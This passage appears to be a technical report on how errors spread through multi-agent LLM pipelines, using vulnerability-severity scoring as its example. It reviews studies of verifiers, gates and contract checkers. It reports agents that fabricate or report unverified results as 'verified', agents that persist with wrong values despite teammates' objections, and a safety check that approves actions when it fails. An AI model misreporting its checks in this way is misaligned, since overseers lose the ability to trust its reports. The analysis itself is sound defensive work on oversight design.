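Part of the drift may come from always choosing the most likely label. Suppose 100 descriptions read alike and none mentions an account, but 60 of the flaws need no privileges and 40 need low privileges. The best single guess for each is "none", which is right 60 times. If scope is unchanged and the other labels are all at their most severe, each of the 40 mistakes raises a score from 8.8 to 9.8, moving the flaw from High to Critical even though the agent misread nothing. When the more common label is also the more severe one, an agent that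 always picks the most likely label will overfill the queue.

### Accuracy per metric and error in the score

The agent with the most accurate labels may not produce the most accurate scores, because some mistakes change the score more than others. Suppose 100 reports should each score 6.5. An agent that wrongly returns C:H for four of them adds 6.4 points in total and pushes those four over the threshold. An agent that wrongly returns "local" for six is less accurate, but it subtracts 6.0 points in total and pushes none over. The effect also varies within a single field. On the same flaw, returning "adjacent" instead of "network" lowers the score by 0.8 points, while returning "physical" lowers it by 2.2.

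Ma and colleagues report a possible case of this. Their system predicts scores from early reports, on average 38 days before the NVD publishes one. It gives scope and the three impact metrics to small trained classifiers, and the other four metrics to GPT-4o-mini. On those four, a trained classifier was the more accurate:

| Metric | GPT-4o-mini | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 80.61% | 90.48% |
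| Attack complexity | 87.19% | 91.66% |
| Privileges required | 79.38% | 86.13% |
| User interaction | 85.55% | 90.83% |

Yet the mixed system's average score error on 851 test reports was 0.7239 points, compared with 0.8145 for the best trained model that handled all eight metrics alone. Ma and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on each metric and low error in the final score are different objectives.

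The principle is sound, but this comparison doesn't establish that the language model caused the gain. The mixed system uses separate classifiers for scope and each impact metric, while the system it was compared with uses one model for everything, so the improvement could come from those four metrics. The accuracies come from validation data and the score errors from test data. The average also leaves out reports for which the system produced no complete vector, and the researchers ran no significance test.

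Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, offer a cleaner contrast. They gave three models the same reports from GitHub and computed F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1. Averaged over the eight metrics, the models were almost level, but the severity levels computed from their labels were not:

| Model | Average F1 per metric | F1 for severity level |
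|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.778 | 0.572 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.783 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.781 | 0.405 |

Pan and colleagues explain that some metrics affect the severity level more than others, and that opposite mistakes in one vector can cancel out. GPT-4.1's results fit the first point, since it was the best of the three models on scope but the worst on attack vector, where a mistake can change the score by more than a point.

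Errors also cluster in the same reports, so a team that multiplies per-field accuracies would expect too many wrong vectors and too few mistakes in each wrong one. In a sample of 2,000 entries, the language model that Dixit and colleagues trained got 87.5% of individual labels right. If mistakes in the eight fields were independent, at most 34% of its vectors could be entirely correct, but 48.0% were.

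A team also can't assume that its errors will run in the same direction as those in someone else's study. Pan and colleagues looked at 72 cases of stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a website and it later runs in visitors' browsers. The NVD rates scope as "changed" in all of them, because the damage crosses from the server to the browser. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best of the three models got 11 right. For a typical flaw of this kind, a false "unchanged" lowers the score from 5.4 to 4.6. In the bug bounty study, the models made the opposite mistake, a false "changed". When Pan and colleagues added similar cases to the prompt, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 59, so changing the prompt can also make an old confusion matrix useless.

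Every figure in these studies is only as reliable as the reference labels behind it. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Pan and colleagues had eight security practitioners review 320 labels from their own trained model, 36 of which differed from the NVD. For 18 of the 36, the practitioners judged that the public information didn't settle the answer or that the NVD might be wrong. The model's error rate is 11% if those 18 count as errors and about 6% if they don't. In the 1,000-report example, the urgent queue would hold 188 reports if the confidentiality label had an error rate of 11% in each direction, and 148 if the rate were 6%.

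## Whether later stages notice the error, and where a check should go

The scoring formula accepts every permitted label, including wrong ones. If the company sent the form to a second agent instead, perhaps one that writes a summary for the engineers, that agent might notice that a label doesn't fit the report. Researchers have found that some agents pass over plain contradictions, while others point them out almost every time. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the later agent can compare the message with.

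### Contradictions that nobody acted on

Wang and colleagues, whose definitions of fault, error and failure this report uses, also measured how often agents overlook a mistake. They examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from the Who&When collection. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, the step at which the failing output appeared, and any earlier message or observation that contradicted the mistake.

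In the Who&When runs, the mistake entered at a median of 0.18 of the run's length, or step 9 of a 50-step run. The median distance from there to the failing output was 0.67 of the run, so the agents usually had plenty of time to notice. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something contradicted the mistake before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only 7. In 60 of the 68 (88%), the contradiction was in an agent's input and no agent acted on it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 an agent mentioned it but continued anyway. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

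Wang and colleagues used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, as the annotator and give no figure for its agreement with human annotators. They compare its results with the human labels in Who&When, which mark the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Claude placed the fault within one step of the marked step in 59% of the 88 runs. The comparison is only a partial check, because a fault can enter well before the marked step and because the labels don't cover the judgements about ignored evidence.

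The sample also consists only of failed runs, so it excludes those in which agents repaired a mistake and finished the task. Even for failed runs, the records omit any fault that the agents fully repaired, because they cover only the fault that persisted to the end. In 11 runs, Claude placed the fault later than the human annotator did, mostly because the agents had corrected the error the annotator blamed and then failed for another reason.

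Agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and no response completely removed the mistake. This is less surprising given how the runs were selected, because a run in which the mistake was removed would probably have succeeded or been recorded with a different fault. The way the responses failed is more informative. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

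Agents rarely caught each other's mistakes in these runs. A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs. The agent that made the mistake or the agent directing it flagged 17 of these, a tool or verifier flagged 9, and other agents flagged only 3.

Verification steps failed often too. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, distinguishes 14 kinds of multi-agent failure. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe MAST's three main groups as failures of specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification. Wang and colleagues applied the taxonomy to their 95 runs and found missing or incomplete verification in 44 and incorrect verification in 44, though a run could have both.

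"Incorrect verification" covers different situations. Of those 44 runs, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, and 6 with a corrupted handoff. After a corrupted handoff, the verifier could approve a sound answer to the wrong question. The vulnerability pipeline would have this problem if the intake software cut off the end of a long email, because a reviewing agent that received the same shortened text would find the labels well supported.

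### Agents that report a colleague's mistake

Agents can also be good at noticing errors, though a scoring mistake hid this in one experiment. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) re-examined that experiment, in which three agents planned a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and told it to repeat that city in every update. The planner and the advisor had the right city. The agents exchanged no messages in some trials and received everything their teammates wrote in others.

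In the original analysis, a language model judged each output against six facts about the trip and flagged every statement that was incompatible with one of them. Letting agents share messages raised the proportion of flagged facts from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues took this as evidence that the wrong city spread from agent to agent. But the judge would also flag a sentence in which an agent caught the mistake, such as "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

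For the new analysis, three judges from different companies decided whether each output asserted a wrong value as its own or attributed it to someone else. By this measure, sharing messages changed the rate of asserted errors by −0.021 (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). The planner or the advisor could have picked up the wrong city in 50 outputs. In 49, the agent attributed the wrong city to another source, and in the other it gave the correct city. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that the error had spread.

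A company that evaluated its own agents with the first kind of judge would penalise those that point out a wrong label. An agent that accepted "local" without comment would score higher than one that wrote "the form says local, but the report describes an attack over the internet".

The error was fairly easy to notice in this experiment because the agents had instructions to flag discrepancies explicitly and could compare the wrong city with the correct one. The result doesn't depend entirely on those instructions, because agents still flagged the wrong values in later trials without them. It does vary with the model and the judge. With Llama-3.3-70B, 2 of 40 outputs adopted the wrong city. With Claude Haiku 4.5, in 40 new trials per condition, sharing messages lowered asserted errors by 0.051 when two judges had to agree and raised them by 0.016 when one was enough. With Claude Opus 5.5,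 in 16 trials per condition, sharing messages lowered them from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge and from 0.212 to 0.047 according to the other. Nobody has yet checked any of these labels by hand.

Noticing an error also did little to correct it at the source. The Haiku booking agent stated the wrong city in 96% of its outputs without messages, and in 80% when it could read its teammates' objections.

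### A wrong figure on its way through four agents

The planner and the advisor could compare the wrong city with their own instructions. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies what happens when later agents have only the previous agent's text. Its pipeline answers questions about companies' financial filings. A researcher agent extracts figures, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks it for internal consistency.

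After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three numbers for each of 140 questions, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In the paper's illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% increase from the altered figure, the writer describes "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the well-reasoned text.

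Singh and Pawar then searched each agent's output for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o judged the text without seeing the filing, and a simple program, the matcher, compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Output of | GPT-4o judge | Matcher | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| researcher, after the changes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
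| reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents transform them. This is plausible, because checking an 8.3% increase requires the two figures it was calculated from. But some of the fall in detection may come from the writer agent omitting the altered number, since every percentage in the table is a share of all 346 errors, including any that a later agent left out. In another run of the pipeline, with a different model and no checks, the altered number was still present in 92.2% of cases after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end. These counts can understate how many errors survive, because a search for the altered number can miss a growth rate calculated from it.

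The judge's 72.0% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, which Singh and Pawar don't give, because a judge that called every number suspicious would find all 346 errors. They tested four other models on the researcher's output, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. Every model whose results they broke down by error type found false percentages more often than false dollar amounts. An impossible growth rate is obviously wrong, but a cost that is 13% too high could easily belong to a real company. A false C:H on a vulnerability form is plausible in the same way, because many real flaws have that label.

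Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report the opposite trend. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire and scored each answer for unsupported claims, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Each agent saw the original question and all previous answers, and could draw on what its model had learned about these topics in training. Training rarely gives a model the figure for one company's costs.

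However, differences between the models may explain much of the improvement. The paper's average score for each model exactly matches the average for one position in the chain. GPT-5.3's average of 0.4176 is the mean of the first-agent scores in the two kinds of chain, and Llama-3-70B's 0.2724 is the third agent's score. GPT-5.3 therefore appears to have always gone first and Llama last. If so, the design can't separate the benefit of a third opinion from the difference between two models.

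But factual accuracy fell in the same chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that the next agent corrected or weakened 54.6% and made 7.3% worse. In another 15.2% of cases, the claim disappeared or the agent "corrected" something that had been right. A second agent reviewing vulnerability labels could similarly change some false C:H labels to C:N, along with some correct ones.

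### What the gates compared the figures with

Singh and Pawar's best-known result comes from comparing three versions of their pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, the second had a check after the last agent, and the third had a gate at each of the three handoffs. Each gate compared the numbers with reference values, marked the wrong ones and passed a correction to the next agent.

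| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered numbers still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They take this to mean that a check's timing matters more than its method. But the check at the end was designed only to detect errors. No agent came after it to correct the report, which went out unchanged. The first two versions therefore produced reports in the same way, and the difference of 2.3 percentage points between them is presumably due to chance. The experiment shows that gates that can correct errors do much better than a check that can't. To isolate the effect of timing, it would have needed a final check that used the same reference values to correct or withhold the report.

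The reference values also make the 16.2% a best case. In the detection experiment, the matcher used the benchmark's correct answers, its supporting passages and the researcher's text from before the program altered it. The gates were matchers of the same kind, with a tolerance of 2% instead of 1%, and Singh and Pawar describe them as comparing numbers with "reference values". A program that has the unaltered text can find an alteration by comparing the two versions, but a company has no unaltered version of its agent's answer. It also lacks the correct labels for a report, because it needs the classifying agent to produce them.

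This also explains why only one of the gates' 266 interventions rejected a correct value. A gate that has to work out the right label from an email would make this mistake more often.

In 87 of the 266 cases (33%), the gate removed the wrong figure but the next agent never inserted the correct one, even though it was available, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the lower consistency score to these gaps. Part of the difference may be noise, though, since the two versions without gates differ by 0.28 points for no apparent reason.

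### Multiplying reliabilities

A common rule of thumb is that if each of *n* stages is right with probability *p*, the whole process is right with probability *pⁿ*. Four stages at 95% give 81%, and ten give 60%. The rule assumes that one mistake anywhere spoils the result, that no later stage repairs it, and that the stages fail independently.

Without independence, the individual rates don't determine the result. If four stages each fail on 5% of cases and never on the same case, 20% of cases go wrong and the process is right 80% of the time. If all four fail on the same 5%, perhaps the vaguest reports, it is right 95% of the time. The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities, where *Aᵢ* means that stage *i* is right:

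```
P(all right) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × ...
```

Mistakes tend to cluster on difficult cases, so *pⁿ*, which assumes that mistakes are independent, is often too pessimistic. For example, Dixit and colleagues found far more completely correct CVSS vectors than we would expect if mistakes in the eight labels were independent.

Multiplying the accuracies of the steps adds no information about the vulnerability pipeline. If the agent gets 95% of forms right and the formula never miscalculates, 95% of the scores will be right, plus the occasional one where a wrong form happens to get the right score. Adding more deterministic steps would not change that figure.

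Adding an agent that can revise the labels would change it in either direction. Let *q* be the share of forms that are correct when they reach this agent, *c* the chance that it repairs a wrong form, and *b* the chance that it spoils a correct one. Afterwards, the correct share is

```
q' = q × (1 − b) + (1 − q) × c
```

A reviewer increases the share of correct forms only if (1 − *q*) × *c* is greater than *q* × *b*, where *q* is the share the first agent gets right, *c* is the chance that the reviewer repairs a wrong form, and *b* is the chance that it spoils a correct one. At *q* = 0.95, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to repair a wrong form as to spoil a correct one, and this ratio rises as the first agent gets more accurate. A reviewer that repairs half of all wrong forms and spoils 3% of the correct ones lowers the correct share from 95% to 94.65%.

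When failures cluster, a chain of workers succeeds more often than *pⁿ* predicts, but a series of checks misses more errors than the product of the miss rates predicts. If three checks each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 20% do.

Singh and Pawar's own data show how large this effect can be. They predict the share of surviving errors by multiplying the share that each gate missed:

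```
0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106
```

The predicted figure is 10.6%, but the measured figure is 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to errors that the gates missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted a number. The three factors already include everything the gates missed, so these errors can't explain the difference.

The more serious problem is that the gates did not miss errors independently. At least one gate caught 76.9% of the errors, compared with the 89.4% expected from independent gates. The other 23.1% got past all three, more than twice the predicted share. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. Independent gates with the stated rates would have caught about 48 of those 85 at the next two handoffs. The actual gates, which applied the same kind of matcher to the same reference values as the first, caught 5.

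Survival was 16.2%. It can be below 23.1% because some numbers drop out of the report without being caught by a gate. The prediction badly underestimates how many errors escape the gates, but it also ignores the escaped errors that later agents happen to discard. These two mistakes partly cancel, which brings the prediction closer to the measured survival.

### What an amplification factor of 17.2 measures

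The scaling study by Kim and colleagues also bears on where to put checks. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and system design on six benchmarks, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. In the independent design, several agents worked in parallel and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, one agent directed the others and reviewed their results. The paper reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in the independent design and 4.4 in the centralised one.

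The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, so 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call these trace-level factors and estimate them from the text the agents produce as they work. Their task-level factor, the error rate of the multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, is between about 1.1 and 1.3.

The paper's averages confirm that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. A single agent succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and the independent design on 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. For the ratio to be 17.2, the independent design would need a failure rate above 900%.

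A proof in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. Suppose *n* agents each err independently with probability *p*, and a single surviving error spoils the combined result. The combined failure rate is then at most *n* times *p*. With four agents and *p* = 5%, it is 18.5%, or 3.7 times the rate of a single agent. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, so under these assumptions the ratio could not reach 17.2. The passage with the proof also cites 17.2 and 4.4 as error-amplification factors, which makes the misreading easy.

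Kim and colleagues' introduction attributes the 17.2 figure to mistakes that "cascade to the final output", but in their statistical analysis the trace-level factor has no significant relationship with performance (p = 0.658) after accounting for other features such as efficiency and overhead. The centralised design had a reviewer and wasted less work on failed coordination, which is mild evidence for having someone compare results before combining them. The study doesn't show how many wrong answers a checkpoint prevents. Its independent agents also work side by side, so it provides little evidence about a label that passes from an agent to a formula.

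### Where the check belongs

The evidence favours a check at the first handoff, between the classifying agent and the formula, though for narrower reasons than the headline figures suggest. A check there has to examine only a single value in a named field, and the report that could contradict that value is available alongside it. The first gate in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had the same advantage, and it accounted for nearly all of the three gates' combined effect.

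In their pipeline, a late check also had to work from prose in which the original figure was hard to recover. The CVSS formula loses less information if the company stores the vector. A check that runs after the formula but still has the vector and the report can find the same wrong labels as one that runs before it, and recalculating the score takes almost no computation. But the check needs the labels, which can't be recovered from the score alone, and a dashboard or customer notice may copy only the score. The latest sensible point for a check is therefore just before the score leaves the pipeline or enters the queue. Putting it before the formula ensures that there is no unchecked score to copy.

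The check should read the report as it arrived, because a check that reads the classifying agent's summary can miss anything the summary omits. In 13 of the 95 failed runs, the fault entered before the agents started work, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled or substituted task. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer with access to the neglected evidence could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs, more than any other kind of control they considered. They didn't rerun the agents with such a reviewer, so they don't know how many of these problems it would have caught.

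The check must be able to hold the form back or replace the label, because a note beside the label is not enough either. The booking agent repeated the wrong city in most of its outputs while the other agents on its team objected, and a comment would have no effect on the formula. When the check replaces the label, a formula is a better receiver than an agent because it always uses the new label. The agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline failed to insert the corrected value in a third of the cases.

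If the company asks the agent to classify the report again after an alarm, it should give the agent the report without the earlier answer. Otherwise the agent may make a new plan around its old belief, as the agents in the failed runs did.

Extra checks are worth their cost mainly when they use different information, such as details of the product that the report leaves out.

How many errors a gate would catch in the vulnerability pipeline is unknown. Singh and Pawar's first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, but it had the correct values, and the errors were random changes to numbers. An agent's own mistakes are more likely to look reasonable, and a gate that has only the report must interpret the same ambiguous sentences that misled the agent.

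Any label that returns to the agent as a worked example also needs a check, because it creates the feedback loop described earlier. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how an error spreads through a network of agents and finds that it grows in the early stages if *β* × *ρ(A)* exceeds *δ*. Here *β* is how readily an agent adopts an error, *δ* is the rate at which errors disappear, and *ρ(A)* measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. In a strictly one-way pipeline, *ρ(A)* is zero, so a wrong label can travel to the end but can't keep multiplying. Storing the label as an example makes *ρ(A)* positive. Singh and Pawar also recommend a check before anything enters an agent's memory, because any error in an entry reaches every agent that later reads it.

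## Checking the label against written rules

The simplest check between the classifying agent and the formula is a program that compares each form with a contract, a set of written rules on what a handoff may contain beyond its format. The program uses no language model, so it always gives the same result for the same form. Like any message-only check, it can't tell a right label from a wrong one if everything it reads is the same in both cases. Most of the work in writing a contract is therefore making the form include more than eight letters.

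### A contract for the vulnerability form

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes giving each rule an identifier that never changes, so that old logs and test results still point to the right rule after the contract has grown. The contract contains no code, and the person accountable for the decision approves it. Song illustrates the method with worked examples and reports no controlled experiment. For the vulnerability pipeline, a contract might look like this:

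```
Contract: vulnerability form, version 4     Owner: head of product security

R01  Each of the eight metrics appears exactly once, with a CVSS 3.1 value.
R02  Each label comes with a sentence copied from the report.
     C:N, I:N and A:N may come with "not stated" instead.
R03  These combinations may not occur:
     a  "readable before the attack: everything" with C:L or C:H
     b  a hosted product with AV:L or AV:P
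     c  C:N, I:N and A:N together
R04  The copied sentences occur in the report stored under the form's number.
R05  The agent's instructions and the formula use the same CVSS version.
```

The agent fills in the labels, the copied sentences and a new field for what the attacker could already read. The intake system supplies the report number and the product.

| Rule | An error it catches | Response |
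|---|---|---|
| R01 | "remote", a missing metric, or AV:N and AV:L on one form | stop, and ask the agent for a new form |
| R02 | a label for which the agent has no sentence or invents one | divert to a person |
| R03a | the false C:H on report 4127 | divert to a person |
| R03b | the false "local" for the record-keeping application | divert to a person |
| R03c | a password request filed as a harmless flaw | divert to a person |
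| R04 | reports 4127 and 4128 with their numbers exchanged | correct the number, or divert |
| R05 | a label chosen under the CVSS 3.0 definitions | stop the pipeline |

The schema check already covers most of R01, but the rule is useful only if it runs as code. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent programs call a language model. They found 268 requirements, such as list lengths and permitted names, that code could have checked but that appeared only in the prompt. For example, the prompt in TradingAgents specifies at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

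R02 catches labels that have no basis in the report. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar rule. One agent turns a user's request into a list of requirements for other agents, and code drops any requirement whose quotation doesn't appear word for word in the request, ignoring differences in spacing. The agent can still quote the request accurately and misread it. In runs without an attacker, using the small model Qwen3-8B, only 70.4% of the listed requirements had the same meaning as one the user had set.

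The exception for "not stated" follows Song's distinction between missing evidence and evidence of absence. A report that doesn't mention leaked data usually describes a flaw that leaks none, so the company can accept C:N. A report that doesn't mention the attacker's position supports neither "local" nor "network", so that form goes to a person. Many reports also don't mention user interaction. If R02 stops too many correct forms for this reason, the owner may have to accept missing evidence there too.

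### Combinations, identity and version

CVSS permits every combination of its eight labels, so R03 must also use other fields or the company's own policy. Rule R03a catches the wrong C:H label in report 4127 if the agent records that the account could already read every record, because the two entries then contradict each other. If the agent overlooks that sentence in the report, it may fill in both fields wrongly, and the form passes the check. Rule R03b covers products that run only on the company's servers, where an outside attacker has no local access. An employee might have it, so a person decides these cases. Rule R03c also stops reports of harmless bugs, for which three "none" labels are correct. The company accepts these false alarms to keep misdirected mail from going unnoticed with a score of 0.0.

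Rules of this kind already exist for published vulnerability data. The standards body OASIS maintains the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format for security advisories. One of its recommended tests checks that if a product already has the fix, a CVSS score adapted to that product is zero. The standard gives an example that fails this test because a fixed product still has a score of 6.5. A draft of the next edition, *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2025), lists 55 mandatory tests, including ones for contradictory product status and miscalculated CVSS scores.

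According to an entry in Red Hat's issue tracker, software that accepts an advisory with such a contradiction might try to apply a fix to a version that already has it and leave the vulnerable version unpatched, while software that rejects the file as invalid may ignore all the information in it.

R04 catches the swap of 4127 and 4128 because each form would quote the other report. If exactly one stored report contains all the quoted sentences, the program can put the right number on the form. A pattern check couldn't find this error. For instance, the CSAF pattern for vulnerability identifiers requires "CVE", a four-digit year and at least four more digits, so any other flaw's identifier also matches.

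The company could also make it impossible for the agent to swap two numbers by giving it one report at a time and having the surrounding program write the number on the form. Weng and colleagues distinguish requirements like this, which the model cannot break, from those that code checks.

For R05, the program should read the version from the instruction file that the agent ran with, because an agent asked to state its version might write the one that the form expects. The format in NVD's *JSON 1.1 Vulnerability Feed* accepts both versions 3.0 and 3.1, which suits an archive but would not reveal that a sender and a receiver use different definitions. DefectDojo's *CSAF* describes a stricter approach, in which the vulnerability management tool rejects advisories in the pre-2.0 format with a clear message so that it doesn't misread them.

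Automatic conversion is riskier than rejection here. OASIS lets a tool upgrade a score from CVSS 3.0 to 3.1 if it also recomputes the number, but the tool would recompute it from the old labels. The flaw discussed earlier, which depends on an administrator's setting, would keep its "high" attack complexity and its score of 8.1 instead of getting a 9.8. R05 would no longer flag the form because its version number would be 3.1.

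### Stop, correct or divert

A program can safely correct a value only if a trusted record holds the right one, as the intake system does for the report number. A contradiction between two fields doesn't reveal which one is wrong, so the program has to stop the form or send it to a person. The table above gives each rule its own response, as *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does for each contract. In that system, the default is to block the action, and the alternatives are a safe substitute or a human decision.

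Song adds that a system should record why it withheld an answer. If the report lacks a fact, the company can write to the reporter, but if the form contradicts itself, an engineer has to look at it. A log that records both as "stopped" won't show whether the problem is in the reports or in the agent.

The contract must also cover what happens when the check itself fails. Weng and colleagues describe an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action. Two later safeguards would block the action after an error, but they aren't triggered because the check has already turned the error into an approval. In the vulnerability pipeline, the equivalent mistake would be to send a form on to the formula whenever the rule checker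 crashes.

In the same study, 82% of the places where these programs call a model had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers expected. The programs checked whether a reply could be parsed more often than whether its content was acceptable. The 5.3% figure depends on a judgment about what each call needs. Language models proposed the requirements from a description of the task, without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked them. The researchers found that only 7% of the unmet requirements would break or narrow a possible route to harm if enforced. But they had set aside gaps whose only effect was a failed run or poorer output, and a wrong severity score could easily fall into that group.

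### Maat and its correction

The most detailed test of a contract checker at handoffs is Elina's study of Maat, published in September 2026. Elina works for SynWe Group, the company that develops Maat. The study ran 522 trials across six simulated workflows, each with 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each workflow ran in three modes: without the checker, with the checker only issuing warnings, and with the checker able to halt or redirect a run. Elina planted wrong data that the agents would treat as authoritative, because capable models often don't comply when told to make a mistake. Seven fixed checks scored each run from 0 to 7.

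The 40% discount described at the start is from a separate demonstration, not the 522 trials. The contract allows a discount of at most 10%, so when it is loaded, Maat stops the message from pricing to invoicing and reports the broken rule. Without the contract, Maat can still check the message's shape and fields, but it has no limit to compare the 40% with.

The first version of the paper reported gains of 2.9% to 26.5% for the halting mode. The later audit found that, besides the three scoring programs that credited any early halt, two others accepted any blocking finding as proof of a catch. Elina then read all 94 halts: 45 stopped a planted defect, 13 stopped a real defect that nobody had planted, one was a justified request for help, and 35 were false alarms.

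| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, unexplained halts left out (runs kept) | Change if unexplained halts count as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% (17 of 25) | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% (9 of 25) | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% (19 of 25) | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% (30 of 30) | +7.7% |
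| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6% (44 of 45) | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% (16 of 24) | −21.1% |

When these halts count as failed work, the checked pipeline scores below the unchecked one in four of the six workflows. The last column counts the 39 halts that the revised scoring couldn't tie to a verified defect, a slightly different set from the 35 false alarms Elina identified by reading. In the hospital workflow, the scoring couldn't tie 16 halts to a defect, but Elina found 17 false alarms, so at least one false alarm still received credit.

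A single chain of faults caused 22 of the 35. One safety mechanism kept its state from earlier trials and switched the checks to their strictest level, at which every value needed a recorded source. The checker looked for that record in only one place and missed the sources agents had attached to individual fields. R02 could fail in the same way. If the agent put its copied sentences in a field the program didn't read, every form would break the rule, including the correct ones.

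Even after the correction, a rule that contains the right value and reads the right field stops the error before the next agent can build on it. One rule caught an article priced at €27.99, €21.99 and €19.99 on three marketplaces, and others caught wrong tax treatment. When justified halts came early, model calls cost 17% to 53% less because the later agents never ran.

The table's positive column needs more caution because it leaves out most of the hospital runs, and a justified halt earns full marks even though the run delivers no invoice or triage decision. It also excludes both health insurance scenarios where the right answer was to refuse the claim. Over all insurance runs, the average score was 5.83 with the checker and 5.92 without it.

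The corrected figures are more credible than the first ones because the developer published an audit that undercuts the product. But the same developer produced and classified the results, without significance tests, and outsiders can't reproduce every verdict because the engine is proprietary. Elina has since repaired the faults but had tested the repairs only on saved outputs when the corrected paper appeared.

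Chen and colleagues also found that a rule-based gate can seem more effective than it is. In their runs without an attacker, agents using Qwen3-8B made a wrong decision in 56.2% of 48 tasks. Adding a gate that tested each decision against the listed requirements cut this to 14.6%, but the share of correct decisions stayed at 43.8%. The gate had mostly turned wrong decisions into refusals, which made up 39.6% of the runs with the gate. That is still an improvement if a wrong decision does more harm than a refusal.

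Agents using two stronger models made few mistakes without the gate, and adding it did not reduce them. Wrong decisions rose from 2.8% to 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% with gemma-4-12b, but each increase amounts to three of 36 tasks, and the researchers didn't test it for significance. Part of the problem was the rules, which a model wrote anew for each task. When the researchers gave the Qwen gate the correct requirements, wrong decisions fell to zero and correct ones rose to 60.4%. The vulnerability contract has an advantage over such rules because people write it once and can test it before use.

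### The arithmetic of false alarms

Most forms are correct, so even a rule that seldom stops a correct form can produce as many false alarms as catches. Suppose the agent returns 1,000 forms, of which 50 are wrong. A rule catches 40% of the wrong ones and stops 2% of the correct ones:

| | Halted | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong forms | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct forms | 19 | 931 | 950 |
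| All | 39 | 961 | 1,000 |

The rule halts 20 wrong forms and 19 correct ones, so anyone who opens a halted form has about an even chance of finding an error. The share of wrong forms among those that pass falls from 5% to 3.1%.

Let *w* be the share of forms that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong forms that the rule stops, and *a* the share of correct forms that it stops. Then

```
share of halts that are justified = w × d / ( w × d + (1 − w) × a )
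```

For more than half the halts to be justified, *d/a* must be greater than (1 − *w*)/*w*. At an error rate of 5%, this threshold is 19, the same as for the reviewing agent discussed earlier. The rule in the table has a *d/a* of 20.

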